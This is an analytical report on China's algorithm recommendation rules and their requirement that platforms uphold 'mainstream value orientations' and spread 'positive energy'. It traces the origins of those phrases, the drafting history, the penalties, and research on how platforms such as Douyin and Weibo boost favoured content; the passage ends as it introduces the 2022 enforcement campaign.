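# "Mainstream Value Orientation" and "Positive Energy" in China's Algorithm Recommendation Rules

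## What the 2022 rule requires

The Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (the Provisions) are Chinese rules for companies that use algorithms to choose and order what people see online. Four government agencies issued them on 31 December 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. Some of the duties resemble consumer protection elsewhere. For example, companies must let users switch personalisation off and may not use a shopper's habits to set unreasonable prices. Companies must also "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", which are less usual duties. In official Chinese usage, a mainstream value orientation is agreement with the values that the Communist Party endorses, whether or not most users hold them. "Positive energy" began as a popular phrase for uplifting content and became an official term for content favourable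 to the Party, the state and social harmony.

The rule covers recommender systems, which choose what to show each user. A short-video app has millions of clips but can show only one at a time. The system records what a user watches, likes and skips, and builds a profile from this, often a set of tags such as "football" or "cooking". It then estimates how likely the user is to watch each candidate clip to the end, comment on it or share it, and shows the clips with the highest scores first. The operator decides what the system predicts, and so determines which clips rank highest. Most operators choose some measure of attention because it helps them sell advertising.

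Under Article 3, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, coordinates supervision, while the authorities for telecommunications, public security and market regulation each act within their own remit. The CAC published the August 2021 draft alone. *Translation* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), the English version of the final text from Stanford's DigiChina project, lists the addition of the other three agencies among the main changes from that draft.

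The Provisions rank fairly low in Chinese law. The national legislature passes laws, the State Council (the central government) issues administrative regulations, and ministries and agencies issue departmental rules, which rank below both. The government website that carries the official text (Cyberspace Administration of China, *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定*, 2021) files it with the documents of State Council departments. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's survey of Chinese AI regulation, describes the country's AI rules in general as departmental rules and lesser documents under three basic laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Article 1 of the Provisions cites all three laws and an administrative regulation from 2000, the Internet Information Services Measures.

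The value language appeared earlier in a higher-level law. Lanzhou University's handbook of internet legislation, *网络安全法规摘编手册* (2021), reprints the Cybersecurity Law as the legislature passed it in 2016. Article 6 commits the state to promoting core socialist values, the Party's official list of twelve values, from prosperity and democracy to patriotism and friendship. The Provisions instead put duties of this kind on companies and attach them to particular parts of a product.

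### Which algorithms the Provisions cover

Article 2 lists five kinds of algorithm: those that generate or synthesise content, those that personalise recommendations, those that rank and select, those that filter search results, and those that dispatch work or make decisions. The Provisions apply when a company uses any of them to provide information to users in mainland China. According to 解 and colleagues, this in practice covers news feeds, short video, search rankings and shopping recommendations.

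Article 2 has listed generative algorithms since the first draft in August 2021, more than a year before chatbots became widely used. China has since issued separate rules for synthetic media and for generative AI, but the category remains in Article 2.

### The value clauses

Article 1 lists carrying forward core socialist values among the purposes of the Provisions but creates no duty by itself. The duty is in the first paragraph of Article 6, under which providers "shall" uphold mainstream value orientations, improve their recommendation mechanisms, actively spread positive energy and steer the use of algorithms "upwards and in the direction of good". None of the 35 articles defines these terms or specifies how much positive energy providers must spread. Article 34 leaves interpretation to the four issuing agencies, so a company that wants to know what is enough to comply has to ask its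 regulator or watch how its competitors are treated.

The second paragraph of Article 6 sets more conventional restrictions. Providers may not use recommendation for activities that laws and administrative regulations prohibit, such as harming national security or infringing other people's rights. They may not spread information that those laws prohibit. They must also take measures to prevent and resist "harmful" information (不良信息), a legal category of content that is lawful to some degree but unwelcome. Under Article 9, a provider that finds unlawful information must immediately stop transmitting it, delete it, keep records and report to the authorities. For harmful information, Article 9 refers providers to the CAC's earlier rules on the online "content ecosystem".

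Articles 8 and 10 regulate the recommender system itself. Article 8 requires providers to check their mechanisms, models, data and results regularly, and it bans models that break the law or violate ethics, for example by drawing users into addiction or excessive spending. A model that predicts only watch time is an obvious candidate for this ban, though Article 8 contains no test for when engagement becomes addiction. Under Article 10, which covers user profiles, providers may not record keywords for unlawful or harmful information among a user's interests, or use them as tags for recommending content. Even if someone watches a lawful but "harmful" genre every evening, the provider may not let the system treat that genre as an interest to serve.

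Article 11 requires providers to set up mechanisms for manual intervention and user choice, and to "vigorously present" information that fits mainstream value orientations in key places: the home page and first screen, hot search lists (rankings of the most searched topics), featured selections, topic charts and pop-up windows. This is the most concrete version of the positive duty in the Provisions. Many users see the same content in most of these places, so a company could comply there by having editors fill a few slots, without changing the personalised feed. If an app opens straight into the feed, however, the feed is the first screen. Article 17 gives users a right to refuse targeting by personal characteristics or to switch off algorithmic recommendation, but no clause gives them a right to switch off the mainstream content.

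A mistranslation in Article 12 makes a provision about variety in the feed look to English readers like another instrument of content control. The article encourages providers to use techniques such as 去重 and 打散, and to make their rules for ranking and display more transparent. Toner and colleagues translate 去重 as "content de-weighting", which suggests demoting disfavoured posts. The character 重 can mean "weight" or "repeat", but in this technical phrase 去重 means removing duplicates. 打散 means scattering similar items so that they do not appear in a row.

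Article 18 requires providers to offer special modes and services that make it easy for minors to find information that benefits their physical and mental health. Providers may not push content that could lead minors to copy unsafe behaviour, violate social morals or pick up bad habits, and they may not use recommendation to get minors addicted. JD Supra's *The CAC Introduces New Online Safety Rules For The Protection Of Minors* reports that, under newer measures, companies that offer algorithmic recommendations or generative AI have had to adopt safety systems and technical measures since 1 March 2026 to keep a defined class of information "affecting minors" away from them.

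Article 13 requires providers of news services to hold a permit and bars them from spreading news from organisations outside a range that the state determines. The news a company promotes as mainstream must therefore come from organisations within that range.

### From draft to final text

DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) presents the August 2021 draft in English alongside the Chinese, so readers can compare it with the final text completed four months later. The first paragraph of Article 6 did not change. Core socialist values were already in Article 1 of the draft, at the end of the list of purposes. The final text moved them ahead of national security, which is a change of emphasis rather than a late ideological addition.

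Other changes from the draft were more substantive. The final text added the duty in Article 6 to prevent and resist harmful information. In Article 8, the draft forbade models that violate "public order and good customs", while the final version refers to laws, regulations and ethics. Article 12 changed from "shall" to "are encouraged". Article 10 no longer bans "discriminatory or biased user tags", which Toner and colleagues describe as the removal of an explicit protection against discrimination. Other articles still offer some protection, since Article 4 names fairness as a principle and Article 21 forbids unreasonable differences in price. But the final text has no clause aimed at the tags themselves, such as those that sort users by region or sex, though Article 10 keeps its clause against harmful interests.

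### Penalties

The Provisions divide their duties between two penalty clauses. Article 31 covers breaches of Articles 8, 10 and 14, among others. If a law or an administrative regulation already deals with the breach, the authorities apply that law or regulation. If not, they issue a warning or a public criticism and order the company to correct the problem by a deadline. They suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan only if it refuses or the circumstances are grave.

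Article 32 sets no penalty of its own for breaches of Articles 6, 11 and 18. The authorities handle these breaches under other laws, regulations and departmental rules. The draft grouped the duties differently.

| Duty (final numbering) | August 2021 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Art. 6: mainstream values, positive energy, prohibited content | Other law | Other law |
| Art. 8: no addictive models | Fine of 5,000–30,000 yuan | Fine of 10,000–100,000 yuan |
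| Art. 10: user tags | Fine of 5,000–30,000 yuan | Fine of 10,000–100,000 yuan |
| Art. 11: mainstream content in key places | Fine of 5,000–30,000 yuan | Other law |
| Art. 12: variety and transparency | Fine of 5,000–30,000 yuan | None (encouragement only) |
| Art. 14: no manipulation of lists | Fine of 5,000–30,000 yuan | Fine of 10,000–100,000 yuan |
| Art. 18: minors | Other law | Other law |

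The agencies raised fines in general but removed the duty to display mainstream content from the list of duties they could enforce directly with fines. They gave no reason in the published text.

How much this matters depends on the Cybersecurity Law, which 方, in *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, calls the main legal basis for China's content rules. 方 notes that the law's latest amendment increased platforms' liability for failing to patrol content or to cooperate with regulators. Mondaq's *Revisions to Cybersecurity Law Completed* puts the maximum fines under the amended law, in force since 1 January 2026, at 10 million yuan for companies and 1 million for the individuals directly responsible. A company that lets banned posts circulate could therefore be fined a hundred times the maximum in Article 31. It is much less clear that the law covers a company that only shows too little positive energy,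 since a platform can patrol its content and answer every request from the regulator even if its home page shows only cooking videos.

### Intervening in lists and manipulating them

Article 11 requires companies to intervene in what hot search lists show. Article 14 prohibits them from using algorithms to manipulate topic charts, control hot searches or otherwise interfere with how information appears. On a plain reading, complying with either article could violate the other.

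Part of the conflict comes from translation. In Toner and colleagues' English version, Article 14 contains separate bans: companies may not manipulate lists, "or" carry out acts that influence online public opinion, "or" evade supervision. The Chinese has only a comma, with no "or", before the words about public opinion. It more naturally means that companies may not interfere with the presentation of information and thereby influence public opinion or escape supervision, which would make interference unlawful because of those effects.

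That narrows the conflict but doesn't remove it, since putting patriotic stories at the top of a hot search list is surely meant to influence public opinion. The difference between *manual* intervention in Article 11 and the use of *algorithms* in Article 14 does little to resolve the conflict. Ranking software still displays what an editor chooses, and Article 11 is part of a set of rules about algorithms.

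The drafting history gives a better clue to how Articles 11 and 14 fit together. In the August 2021 draft, the equivalent sentence banned interference that served to favour the company's own products, compete improperly, influence public opinion or evade supervision. The final text moved competition to a separate Article 15. Listed with these other purposes, "influencing online public opinion" looks like something a platform does for its own benefit or for a paying client. Article 14 would then be aimed at private manipulation and Article 11 at the promotion that the state wants, and the two could be consistent. This is an inference, as no sentence in the Provisions exempts work under Article 11 from the ban in Article 14. If it is right, whether a platform may lawfully push a topic up a list depends on the topic and on whose purpose the promotion serves, even though the technique may be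 exactly the same.

The draft allowed the same fine for companies that manipulated their lists and those that neglected mainstream content, but the final Provisions themselves set a fine only for manipulation.

### The 2026 draft revision of the parent regulation

On 3 July 2026 the CAC published a draft that would give much of this a higher legal rank. It revises the Internet Information Services Measures, the 2000 regulation that Article 1 of the Provisions cites. Bird & Bird's *Long overdue changes?* describes an earlier attempt by the CAC, a January 2021 draft that expanded the Measures from 27 articles to 54. The new draft has 94 articles and, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026), brings together duties from dozens of narrower rules, including those on recommendation algorithms.

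The draft text is attached to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026). Article 3 makes Party leadership and the guidance of core socialist values binding principles for internet services and their regulators. Article 12 requires staff to hold to the correct political direction and value orientation. Under Article 23, the state only "encourages" companies and users to produce and spread material that promotes core socialist values, Chinese traditional culture or national unity, but Article 25 requires companies to prevent and resist harmful information and bars it from prominent positions. Article 27 would require companies to stop, remove and report harmful information in the same way as illegal information, whereas the 2022 Provisions set separate procedures for the two.

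A new section of the draft covers "intelligent information services", or online information services that use AI. CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) reports that the section requires labels on AI-generated content and repeats the ban on harmful keywords in user profiles. Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) adds that companies may not force users to use such services. The section also keeps the 2022 ban on manipulating lists and hot searches, but changes one word, so that it forbids interference that "disrupts" (扰乱) public opinion rather than interference that "influences" (影响) it. This change would remove most of the conflict with Article 11, because officials would hardly regard mainstream content as a disruption.

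Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told CCTV News that the draft uses mainstream values to steer algorithms. He expects it to curb fake traffic and manufactured hot topics, keep the presentation of information objective and fair, and correct platforms' habit of putting traffic ahead of guidance. Zhi treats mainstream guidance and objectivity as belonging together, and attributes distortion to commerce. This premise explains how Chinese lawyers can read Articles 11 and 14 as parts of one policy, though critics who consider state guidance a distortion will not accept it.

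Xinhua's *事关互联网信息服务 国家网信办再次公开征求意见* (2026) reports a proposed blacklist for seriously untrustworthy companies and individuals, and powers to restrict accounts and stop a service from registering new users. CCTV News adds that blacklisting could mean exclusion from the business altogether. Adopting the revised Measures would also change how the Provisions work, because Articles 31 and 32 refer to administrative regulations and the Measures would be one.

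The public consultation closed on 2 August 2026. A law-firm bulletin dated 27 August (射手矢, 森脇 and colleagues, 2026, in *出入国管理に関する規定*) still listed the revision as a draft and described its AI provisions as existing lower-level rules incorporated into the basic regulation.

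## Where the two phrases come from

The Provisions do not define "positive energy" (正能量) or "mainstream value orientation", so the best guide to their meaning is how officials used the phrases before 2022.

### From self-help book to slogan

In 2012 the British psychologist Richard Wiseman published *Rip It Up*, a self-help book about becoming happier by changing what you do. Its Chinese title was *Positive Energy*. According to Triggs's *The Ideological Function of "Positive Energy" Discourse*, the language magazine *Yaowen jiaozi* rated the phrase China's most popular catchphrase of the year. Quartz's *What do Chinese authorities want?* reports that early users of the phrase on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, associated it with optimism and a healthy lifestyle. They would describe a heartwarming film as "full of positive energy".

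Wiseman's book probably spread an expression that some people already used. David Bandurski, director of the China Media Project, a research group that follows the Chinese press, searched a newspaper database for the longer phrase "transmitting positive energy to society". He found three articles from July 2011, the year before the book came out, all about concerts by the Taiwanese singer Lo Ta-yu. Wiseman may therefore not deserve all the credit he gets in the group's *Positive Energy*, an entry in a dictionary of Party language.

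Officials quickly took up the phrase "positive energy". On 3 September 2012 Wang Danyan, of the broadcasting regulator's propaganda department, praised a television drama called *Beijing Youth* for transmitting positive energy to society. According to the China Media Project, the most senior official at that event was Lu Wei, then Beijing's propaganda chief and later the head of the CAC. A year later in London, Lu said positive energy should give people confidence and hope and encourage them to love "their country, society and life", a definition that groups patriotism with enjoyment of life.

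Xi Jinping then endorsed the phrase at a forum on literature and art on 15 October 2014. The China Media Project's dictionary wrongly dates the forum to October 2013, a month after Lu's speech. Bandurski's article of November 2014 places it "last month", and the full text that Xinhua released in October 2015 bears the 2014 date. The dictionary entry reuses passages from two of Bandurski's articles, and the error seems to have come from combining them. Officials had therefore been using the phrase for two years, not one, when Xi recommended it to artists.

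Xi (2014), in *Speech at the Forum on Literature and Art*, called a work excellent as long as it has positive energy, moves and enlightens people, spreads, lasts and wins the public's love. He said artists could show what is ugly in society, but that merely recording it, without praising the light or offering moral guidance, could not inspire people to move forward. He also warned them against treating click rates and box-office takings as absolute, and said that economic benefit must give way to social benefit when the two conflict. Officials would later make a similar complaint about algorithms that rank by attention. Xi wanted art to convey values that lead "upwards and towards good" (向上向善), and Article 6 of the Provisions uses the same four characters to set this aim for algorithms.

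"Positive energy" was a new phrase for an old purpose. The China Media Project compares it to "emphasising positive news", a formula earlier leaders used, and links it to "guidance of public opinion", a principle of media control since June 1989. In November 2014 the propaganda chief of Hanzhong, a city in Shaanxi province, told journalists to grasp that guidance correctly and to transmit positive energy. Quartz found that the opposite term, "negative energy", was used for any criticism of the government, and Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing’s War on ‘Negative Energy’* describes a CAC campaign that applied it to online frustration over youth unemployment and conflict between the sexes.

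### What studies of the phrase found

Yang and Tang (2018) argue in *Positive energy* that the expression was useful to the state because its meaning is loose. They draw on the political theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe, who describe how one word can tie unrelated things into a "chain of equivalence", so that each comes to stand for the others. Sharing a story about a kind stranger and sharing a speech by Xi both count as spreading positive energy. Approval of the story can therefore carry over to the speech, an effect that an openly ideological slogan could not have.

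Chen and Wang (2019), in *The Discipline of Happiness*, examine how Xi's propaganda policy can encourage people to speak up online while limiting what they can say. They observed online communities and analyzed official and popular language in the tradition of Michel Foucault, the French philosopher of power and discipline. They argue that "positive energy" shifts the work of controlling speech from censors to users themselves. People learn to treat the state's interests as their own good, and can then express themselves freely without causing trouble. This is a strong claim about what people think, and observation can show that users speak the language, but some may do so from habit, caution or irony.

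Philosophy for Life's *How the CCP took its ‘positive energy’ ideology* cites Chen and Wang's count of 5,318 mentions of "positive energy" in major state media in 2017 and 4,427 in 2018. The blog presents the figures as a sign of growing use, though mentions fell by about a sixth.

The most systematic evidence is a content analysis that Triggs published in the *British Journal of Chinese Studies*. She found 9,842 articles from 2012 to 2016 containing "positive energy" on the website of the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper. She kept those with the phrase in the headline, then removed 186 duplicates and six articles about clean energy, which left 540. She sorted each into one of ten "frames" by its main theme, and recorded the problem it raised and whether its main actor was the government, the people, the media or business.

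The dominant frames were morality, reform, international relations and media management. The morality articles mostly praised ordinary people, such as a boy who collected scrap to pay his father's medical bills. The reform articles called for "anti-corruption positive energy" from officials. The media management articles raised problems more often than those in any other frame, and they presented government supervision of the internet as a source of positive energy. One said that freedom of speech has boundaries. Triggs concludes that the phrase builds agreement around Party rule by presenting social problems as a shared task. She disagrees with scholars who see it mainly as a way to make people cheerful enough to overlook those problems.

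Triggs calls her study exploratory. She coded every article alone and in a foreign language, and selecting articles by headline favours those about positive energy over the far larger number that mention it in passing. Still, the articles she quotes explicitly linked the phrase to state control of the internet years before the Provisions.

All three studies are about language, and they are good evidence of what officials wanted the phrase to evoke. Triggs leaves open whether readers accepted that meaning. None of the studies was designed to measure what recommender systems rank highly. Uplifting clips could fill a feed because of an instruction from the regulator or because people watch them to the end, and counting headlines cannot show which is the cause.

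### "Mainstream" and the core socialist values

In a speech at a Politburo study session on the future of the media on 25 January 2019, Xi listed "mainstream media" and "commercial platforms" as separate things whose relationship officials had to manage. This use of "mainstream" includes the *People's Daily* but excludes a video app with hundreds of millions of users, whereas in English the word usually describes what most people think or watch. Xi also called for expanding the influence of mainstream values so that the Party's voice would travel further and deeper.

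In the same speech, Xi proposed exploring the use of AI in gathering, producing, distributing and receiving news, and using "mainstream value orientation" to harness algorithms (用主流价值导向驾驭"算法"), in order to improve the guidance of public opinion. Chinese officials and scholars have quoted this sentence ever since. The verb 驾驭 ("harness") suggests a driver controlling a horse. "Orientation" is 导向, the word that the older formula uses for the "guidance" of public opinion, so "guidance by mainstream values" would be an equally fair translation. In context, the sentence was mainly about how Party media should use new technology, but the Provisions turned its language into a duty for private companies.

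A 2018 *People's Daily* commentary made the argument before Xi did. It complained that recommendation algorithms considered users' interests and habits but not the quality of content. It argued that every line of code "represents a choice, indicates a judgment and carries values", as quoted in South China Morning Post's *China’s internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote ‘mainstream values’*. The commentary implied that if no ranking is neutral, platforms cannot use technology as an excuse for what they show.

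Which values count as mainstream? Wan Xinrong, in *用主流价值导向驾驭算法的内在动因、本质透视与实践路径*, equates them with the core socialist values. The Party set out these twelve values in 2012, at three levels:

- **for the country:** prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony;
- **for society:** freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law;
- **for the individual:** patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship.

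Most people anywhere would accept most of these words, but the Party decides what they mean. "Democracy" on this list does not include elections in which another party could win power. The list also doesn't rank the values for cases where, say, freedom and harmony conflict. Xi gave a partial ranking at the 2014 arts forum, where he called patriotism the deepest and most lasting of the core values. He wanted the values to be like air, present everywhere and always, until people followed them without noticing.

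### The 2019 content ecosystem rules

Both phrases were applied to recommender systems before the Provisions. In September 2019 the CAC published a draft of its content ecosystem rules. The South China Morning Post reported that the draft directed companies with personalised feeds to build recommendation systems that promote mainstream values. The CAC issued the final rules, *网络信息内容生态治理规定* (2019), that December, and they took effect on 1 March 2020. The draft had listed promoting extravagant lifestyles and flaunting wealth as harmful information, but the final list names neither.

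Article 2 makes core socialist values the foundation of "ecosystem governance", which it defines as promoting positive energy and dealing with unlawful and harmful information. Article 5 lists content that the state encourages people to produce. Article 6 bans eleven kinds of unlawful information, including attacks on the constitution's basic principles, insults to heroes and martyrs, and rumours that disrupt economic or social order. Article 7 lists nine kinds of harmful information that producers must prevent and resist, such as misleading headlines, celebrity scandal, gore and "improper" comment on disasters. Much of what people watch, such as football highlights and recipes, is not listed in Article 6 or 7 and fits Article 5 only weakly at best.

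In the Chinese text, Article 11 only "encourages" (鼓励) platforms to uphold mainstream value orientation and to present the favoured content in prominent places. The Provisions later replaced "encourages" with "shall" (应当) in this and several neighbouring clauses.

| Matter | Content ecosystem rules (2019) | The Provisions (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Upholding mainstream value orientation | Encouraged (Art. 11) | Required (Art. 6) |
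| Spreading positive energy | Part of the definition of governance (Art. 2) | Required of providers (Art. 6) |
| Prominent display of favoured content | Encouraged (Art. 11) | Required (Art. 11) |
| Special modes for minors | Encouraged (Art. 13) | Required (Art. 18) |

The 2019 rules left it unclear whether personalised feeds had to promote mainstream values, a question the Provisions settled two years later. Under Article 12, platforms that use personalised recommendation "shall" build models that meet the requirements of Articles 10 and 11. Article 10 is mandatory, and so is the second paragraph of Article 11, which keeps harmful information out of prominent places. If "requirements" means only these binding parts, platforms had to keep bad content out of their feeds but did not have to promote mainstream values. If it means all of Article 11, apps with personalised feeds had to promote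 those values, while websites edited by hand did not. The draft's wording favours the second reading. The penalties do not resolve the question, because Article 36 covers only breaches of Article 11's second paragraph, and Article 37 covers breaches of Article 12 but does not specify what counts as one.

Article 5 comes closer than anything else in either set of rules to defining the two phrases. It lists seven kinds of content. The first six are Xi Jinping Thought; the Party's theories, policies and major decisions; highlights of economic and social development; core socialist values and the nation's uplifting spirit; answers to public concerns that help people reach a consensus; and material that raises the influence of Chinese culture abroad. The seventh covers any other content that shows taste and responsibility, celebrates truth, goodness and beauty, or promotes unity and stability.

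This list can be read as a definition because of how the 2021 drafters reused the earlier text. Article 11 of the 2019 rules encourages platforms to "actively present" the information specified in Article 5. Article 11 of the Provisions uses the same verb and lists the same kind of prominent places, but replaces the reference to Article 5 with information that "fits mainstream value orientations". "Positive energy" points to the same list, because the 2019 rules set out no other content to promote. Both readings are inferences, since the Provisions do not refer back to Article 5.

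Even as a definition, the list leaves platforms a lot of room. It covers both a clip of firefighters rescuing a dog, which celebrates goodness, and a lecture on Party theory, which falls under the second item. The list turns Yang and Tang's chain of equivalence into law, ranging from the popular meaning of positive energy to the propagandist one. A company could fill its home page with clips like the dog rescue and plausibly claim to comply, but a regulator could just as plausibly reply that the first two items matter more.

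### Official usage since 2025

Xi returned to the subject at a Politburo study session on 28 November 2025. According to the summary released the next day, Xinhua's *Strengthen the Long-Term Mechanism for Online Ecosystem Governance* (2025), he asked officials to guide platforms, individual publishers and the agencies that manage them to become "spreaders of positive energy". The summary's sentence on platforms does not mention algorithms, but in the full speech, published a year later in *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theoretical journal, Xi also uses that sentence to ask platforms to regulate their use of algorithms and prevent the abuse of traffic. Xi (2026), in *使互联网成为思想引领、道德培育、文化传承的重要阵地*, repeats a formula he completed in 2019: positive energy is the general requirement, being able to control the internet is what counts, and using it well is the real skill.

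He also said that good and bad content need clear, recognisable standards. The Provisions do not provide them. The vagueness of "positive energy" may have helped the phrase spread, as Yang and Tang argue, but it is a drawback once companies have to implement the phrase in software.

*Qiushi*'s editors gave the official reasons for all this in the same issue. *持续营造风清气正的网络生态* (2026) ties the online ecosystem to the security of the regime and blames online agitation for unrest in the Middle East and North Africa and for riots in Western cities. It gives equal weight to ordinary complaints, including fraud, the exposure of private data, children hooked on vulgar videos and low-quality AI content. Many Chinese users have reason to care about these complaints, though foreign critics tend to concentrate on the security arguments. The article cites a satisfaction rate of over 95 per cent with campaigns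 to clean up the internet but doesn't name the survey.

Yang Dong, dean of the law school at Renmin University of China, gives the fullest recent account of what the phrases require of a recommender system in *促进网络平台健康规范发展* (2026), also published in *Qiushi*. Yang writes that platforms' review and recommendation mechanisms should unite "positive energy, high quality and large traffic", so that works with depth, warmth and value reach more people. This concerns how a platform distributes attention across everything it carries, so a few patriotic items at the top of a page would not be enough. Yang does not explain how to measure positive energy or what a platform should do when its most popular content lacks it.

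Yang also repeats Xi's call to harness algorithms with mainstream values, alongside demands unrelated to ideology. He wants companies to register their algorithms, submit to security assessments, and make their rules for recommendations, work assignments and prices understandable and open to appeal. He attributes persistent online disorder to three causes: platforms compete in markets whose rules they also set; platforms, agencies and account holders all earn from traffic; and regulation lags behind and is scattered across different laws and departments. The two penalties he cites are for commercial violations, not for showing too little positive energy. One was 5.179 billion yuan in July 2026 for abuse of a dominant market position, and the other was a total of 3.597 billion yuan in April 2026 for e-commerce platforms that failed to vet food sellers.

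## What platforms and regulators have done

A company can change its recommender system in four main ways to comply with Article 6. It can filter out content before ranking, multiply the scores of content it favours, reserve fixed positions for chosen items whatever their scores, or have editors arrange a list by hand.

### Four ways to change a ranking

An invented example shows how these differ. Suppose an app scores each video like this:

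score = chance of finishing + 2 × chance of sharing

For one user, two videos compare as follows.

| Video | Chance of finishing | Chance of sharing | Score | Score with a 1.5 multiplier for positive energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity gossip | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rescue story | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.825 |

The multiplier narrowly lifts the rescue story into first place. A multiplier below about 1.45 would leave the gossip video on top. For a user who likes gossip more, with a 0.70 chance of finishing that video and a 0.15 chance of sharing it, the video would score 1.00 and still rank first. A multiplier therefore shifts every feed toward the same kind of content, but feeds still differ between users.

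With filtering, by contrast, the app might remove the gossip video altogether, because celebrity scandal is on the 2019 list of harmful information. The rescue story would then come first only if nothing else scored above 0.55. If a cooking video scored 0.60, the user would see that first.

A fixed position puts an item on the screen even if its score is close to zero, though users can still scroll past it. Editing by hand gives the most control, but it works only for lists that many people share, since no editorial team could arrange hundreds of millions of personal feeds.

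### What platforms have disclosed

Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, published an explanation of its algorithm in March 2025. A condensed English version, Cognitive Technology Team's *Understanding Douyin's Recommendation Algorithm*, gives the basic formula:

predicted probability of a user action × value weight of that action = recommendation priority

The actions include likes, shares, follows, dislikes and time spent reading comments. The invented score above has the same structure, with a weight of 1 for finishing and 2 for sharing.

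Douyin does not publish the real weights it uses to rank videos. It says that ranking only by how likely users are to take each action would be unfair to good mid-length videos, which fewer people finish, so it also considers the content's characteristics, creators' earnings and "ecosystem health". That last factor could include a bonus for positive energy or a penalty for clickbait, and outsiders cannot tell which.

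Feng reports in *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure* that Douyin also says its algorithm correlates user behaviour with features of the content and does not understand the content itself. If so, the ranking model cannot recognise positive energy on its own, so a reviewer, another model or the person posting has to label it.

Weibo uses labels that posters apply themselves, a scheme its chief executive, Wang Gaofei, described on 30 March 2025 at a forum in Nanning hosted by a CAC bureau. *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法* (Li, Lei and Zhou, 2025) reports that media organisations can apply labels such as "original", "warm", "themed publicity" and "official response" to their posts. Weibo uses the labels to give original posts extra weight in recommendations. Since 2024 it has also helped more positive-energy topics onto its hot search list and given them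 additional traffic.

This is the clearest public description of a platform boosting favoured content, although Wang did not disclose the size of the boost. He said the number of media-hosted topics in the hot search top ten rose by 90% from the first half of 2024 to the second, and that media supplied 96% of the year's trending topics on current affairs. Neither figure measures positive energy, because a newspaper can also host topics about bad news, such as a factory explosion. Without the share for 2023, it is also impossible to know how much of the 96% is due to the scheme.

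At the same forum, Kuaishou, Douyin's main rival, said it uses algorithms to extend the reach of a "positive energy matrix" of mainstream media and government accounts. Executives had good reason to sound cooperative at a CAC event, but Weibo's tags are harder to dismiss as politeness than a general promise to do good, because they are a specific mechanism.

Douyin has disclosed more about filtering. The trade site ganhuoku.cn reports that Douyin combines machine and human review in up to three rounds, and that it checks a video more often and more strictly as its audience grows. Douyin also denies that it force-feeds content to users, but the denial comes from an explanation of how influencers become famous, so it is weak evidence about how Douyin treats official content.

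### What researchers have observed

Platforms were reserving space for positive energy well before the Provisions. In 2018 Weibo suspended its hot search and hot topic lists for a week after criticism that it had promoted vulgar content. The lists returned with a new section called "The New Era". The South China Morning Post reported that this section recommended positive-energy topics ranging from anti-corruption inspections to China's contribution to world economic growth.

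Douyin created a separate trending section called Positive Energy. By June 2018, more than 500 government accounts had promoted positive energy on the app, in videos viewed over 1.6 billion times. Researchers who examined the app screen by screen and analysed more than 800 videos from the section described a new, playful form of patriotism. All the videos came from that section, so the sample cannot show how common such videos were in ordinary feeds.

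Lu and Pan (2022), in *The Pervasive Presence of Chinese Government Content on Douyin Trending Videos*, took a wider sample. They recorded the topics on Douyin's trending page every hour from 18 March to 17 June 2020 and later collected the 50,813 associated videos. Four native Chinese speakers classified the accounts by owner and the topics by subject. Lu and Pan left Covid-19 videos out of the main analysis to capture what official accounts normally post.

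Government, Party and official media accounts produced 42.5% of the trending videos, ordinary users 30.8%, celebrities 14.7% and non-official media 12.0%. Only 33.7% of the official accounts' videos were propaganda, even under a definition broad enough to include notices of road closures. Another 8.1% were positive energy videos, 30.0% were human interest stories, and the rest were breaking news, entertainment and business.

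Lu and Pan define positive energy more narrowly than Chinese regulators do. They count a story about a courier who saves six people as positive energy, but classify one about an exemplary official as propaganda. Together, the two categories come closer to the official meaning and make up about 42% of the official accounts' videos, or 18% of all trending videos. These figures are rough because they include videos about road closures and omit uplifting videos from non-official accounts.

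Topics can reach the trending page because they are popular or because Douyin puts them there, sometimes at the government's request. To isolate the government's choices, Lu and Pan looked separately at topics that only official accounts discussed. The share of propaganda from government and Party accounts rose to 49.8%. The test is imperfect, since a topic may attract only official accounts because nobody else finds it interesting.

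Data collection began less than three weeks after the content ecosystem rules took effect and ended more than 20 months before the Provisions took effect. Article 6 of the Provisions therefore can't explain why the official presence was already this large.

Lu, Pan and two colleagues later studied more than five million videos from over 18,000 official Douyin accounts. *Propaganda from the Bottom Up*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that local governments' videos focus more on everyday public virtue than on ideology or nationalism, and that they receive more likes, shares and comments than central-level videos. An algorithm that rewarded only engagement would therefore already favour the softer kind of official content.

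Audits with automated accounts could help separate popularity from deliberate promotion. In *智能算法如何重构新闻价值?*, Huang, Shi and Chen (2024) used such accounts on a leading Chinese short-video app to measure qualities of the news videos it recommended, such as timeliness, importance and emotional tone. These qualities varied significantly between experimental settings, but the audit did not measure agreement with mainstream values.

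No known audit from 2025 or 2026 isolates the effect of Article 6. Such an audit would be hard to design because the Provisions took effect for every platform in mainland China on the same day, leaving no comparison group. Researchers could check whether official videos reach more viewers than unofficial ones with similar engagement. That might reveal a boost, but it would not show whether Article 6, an older rule or a phone call from an official caused it.

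### Campaigns against addictive feeds, unfair prices and poor working conditions

Chinese regulators often enforce internet rules through campaigns, which set priorities for a few months and press companies to inspect themselves. The CAC started one on algorithms in April 2022, weeks after the Provisions took effect. The notice that launched it is available in English as DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022).

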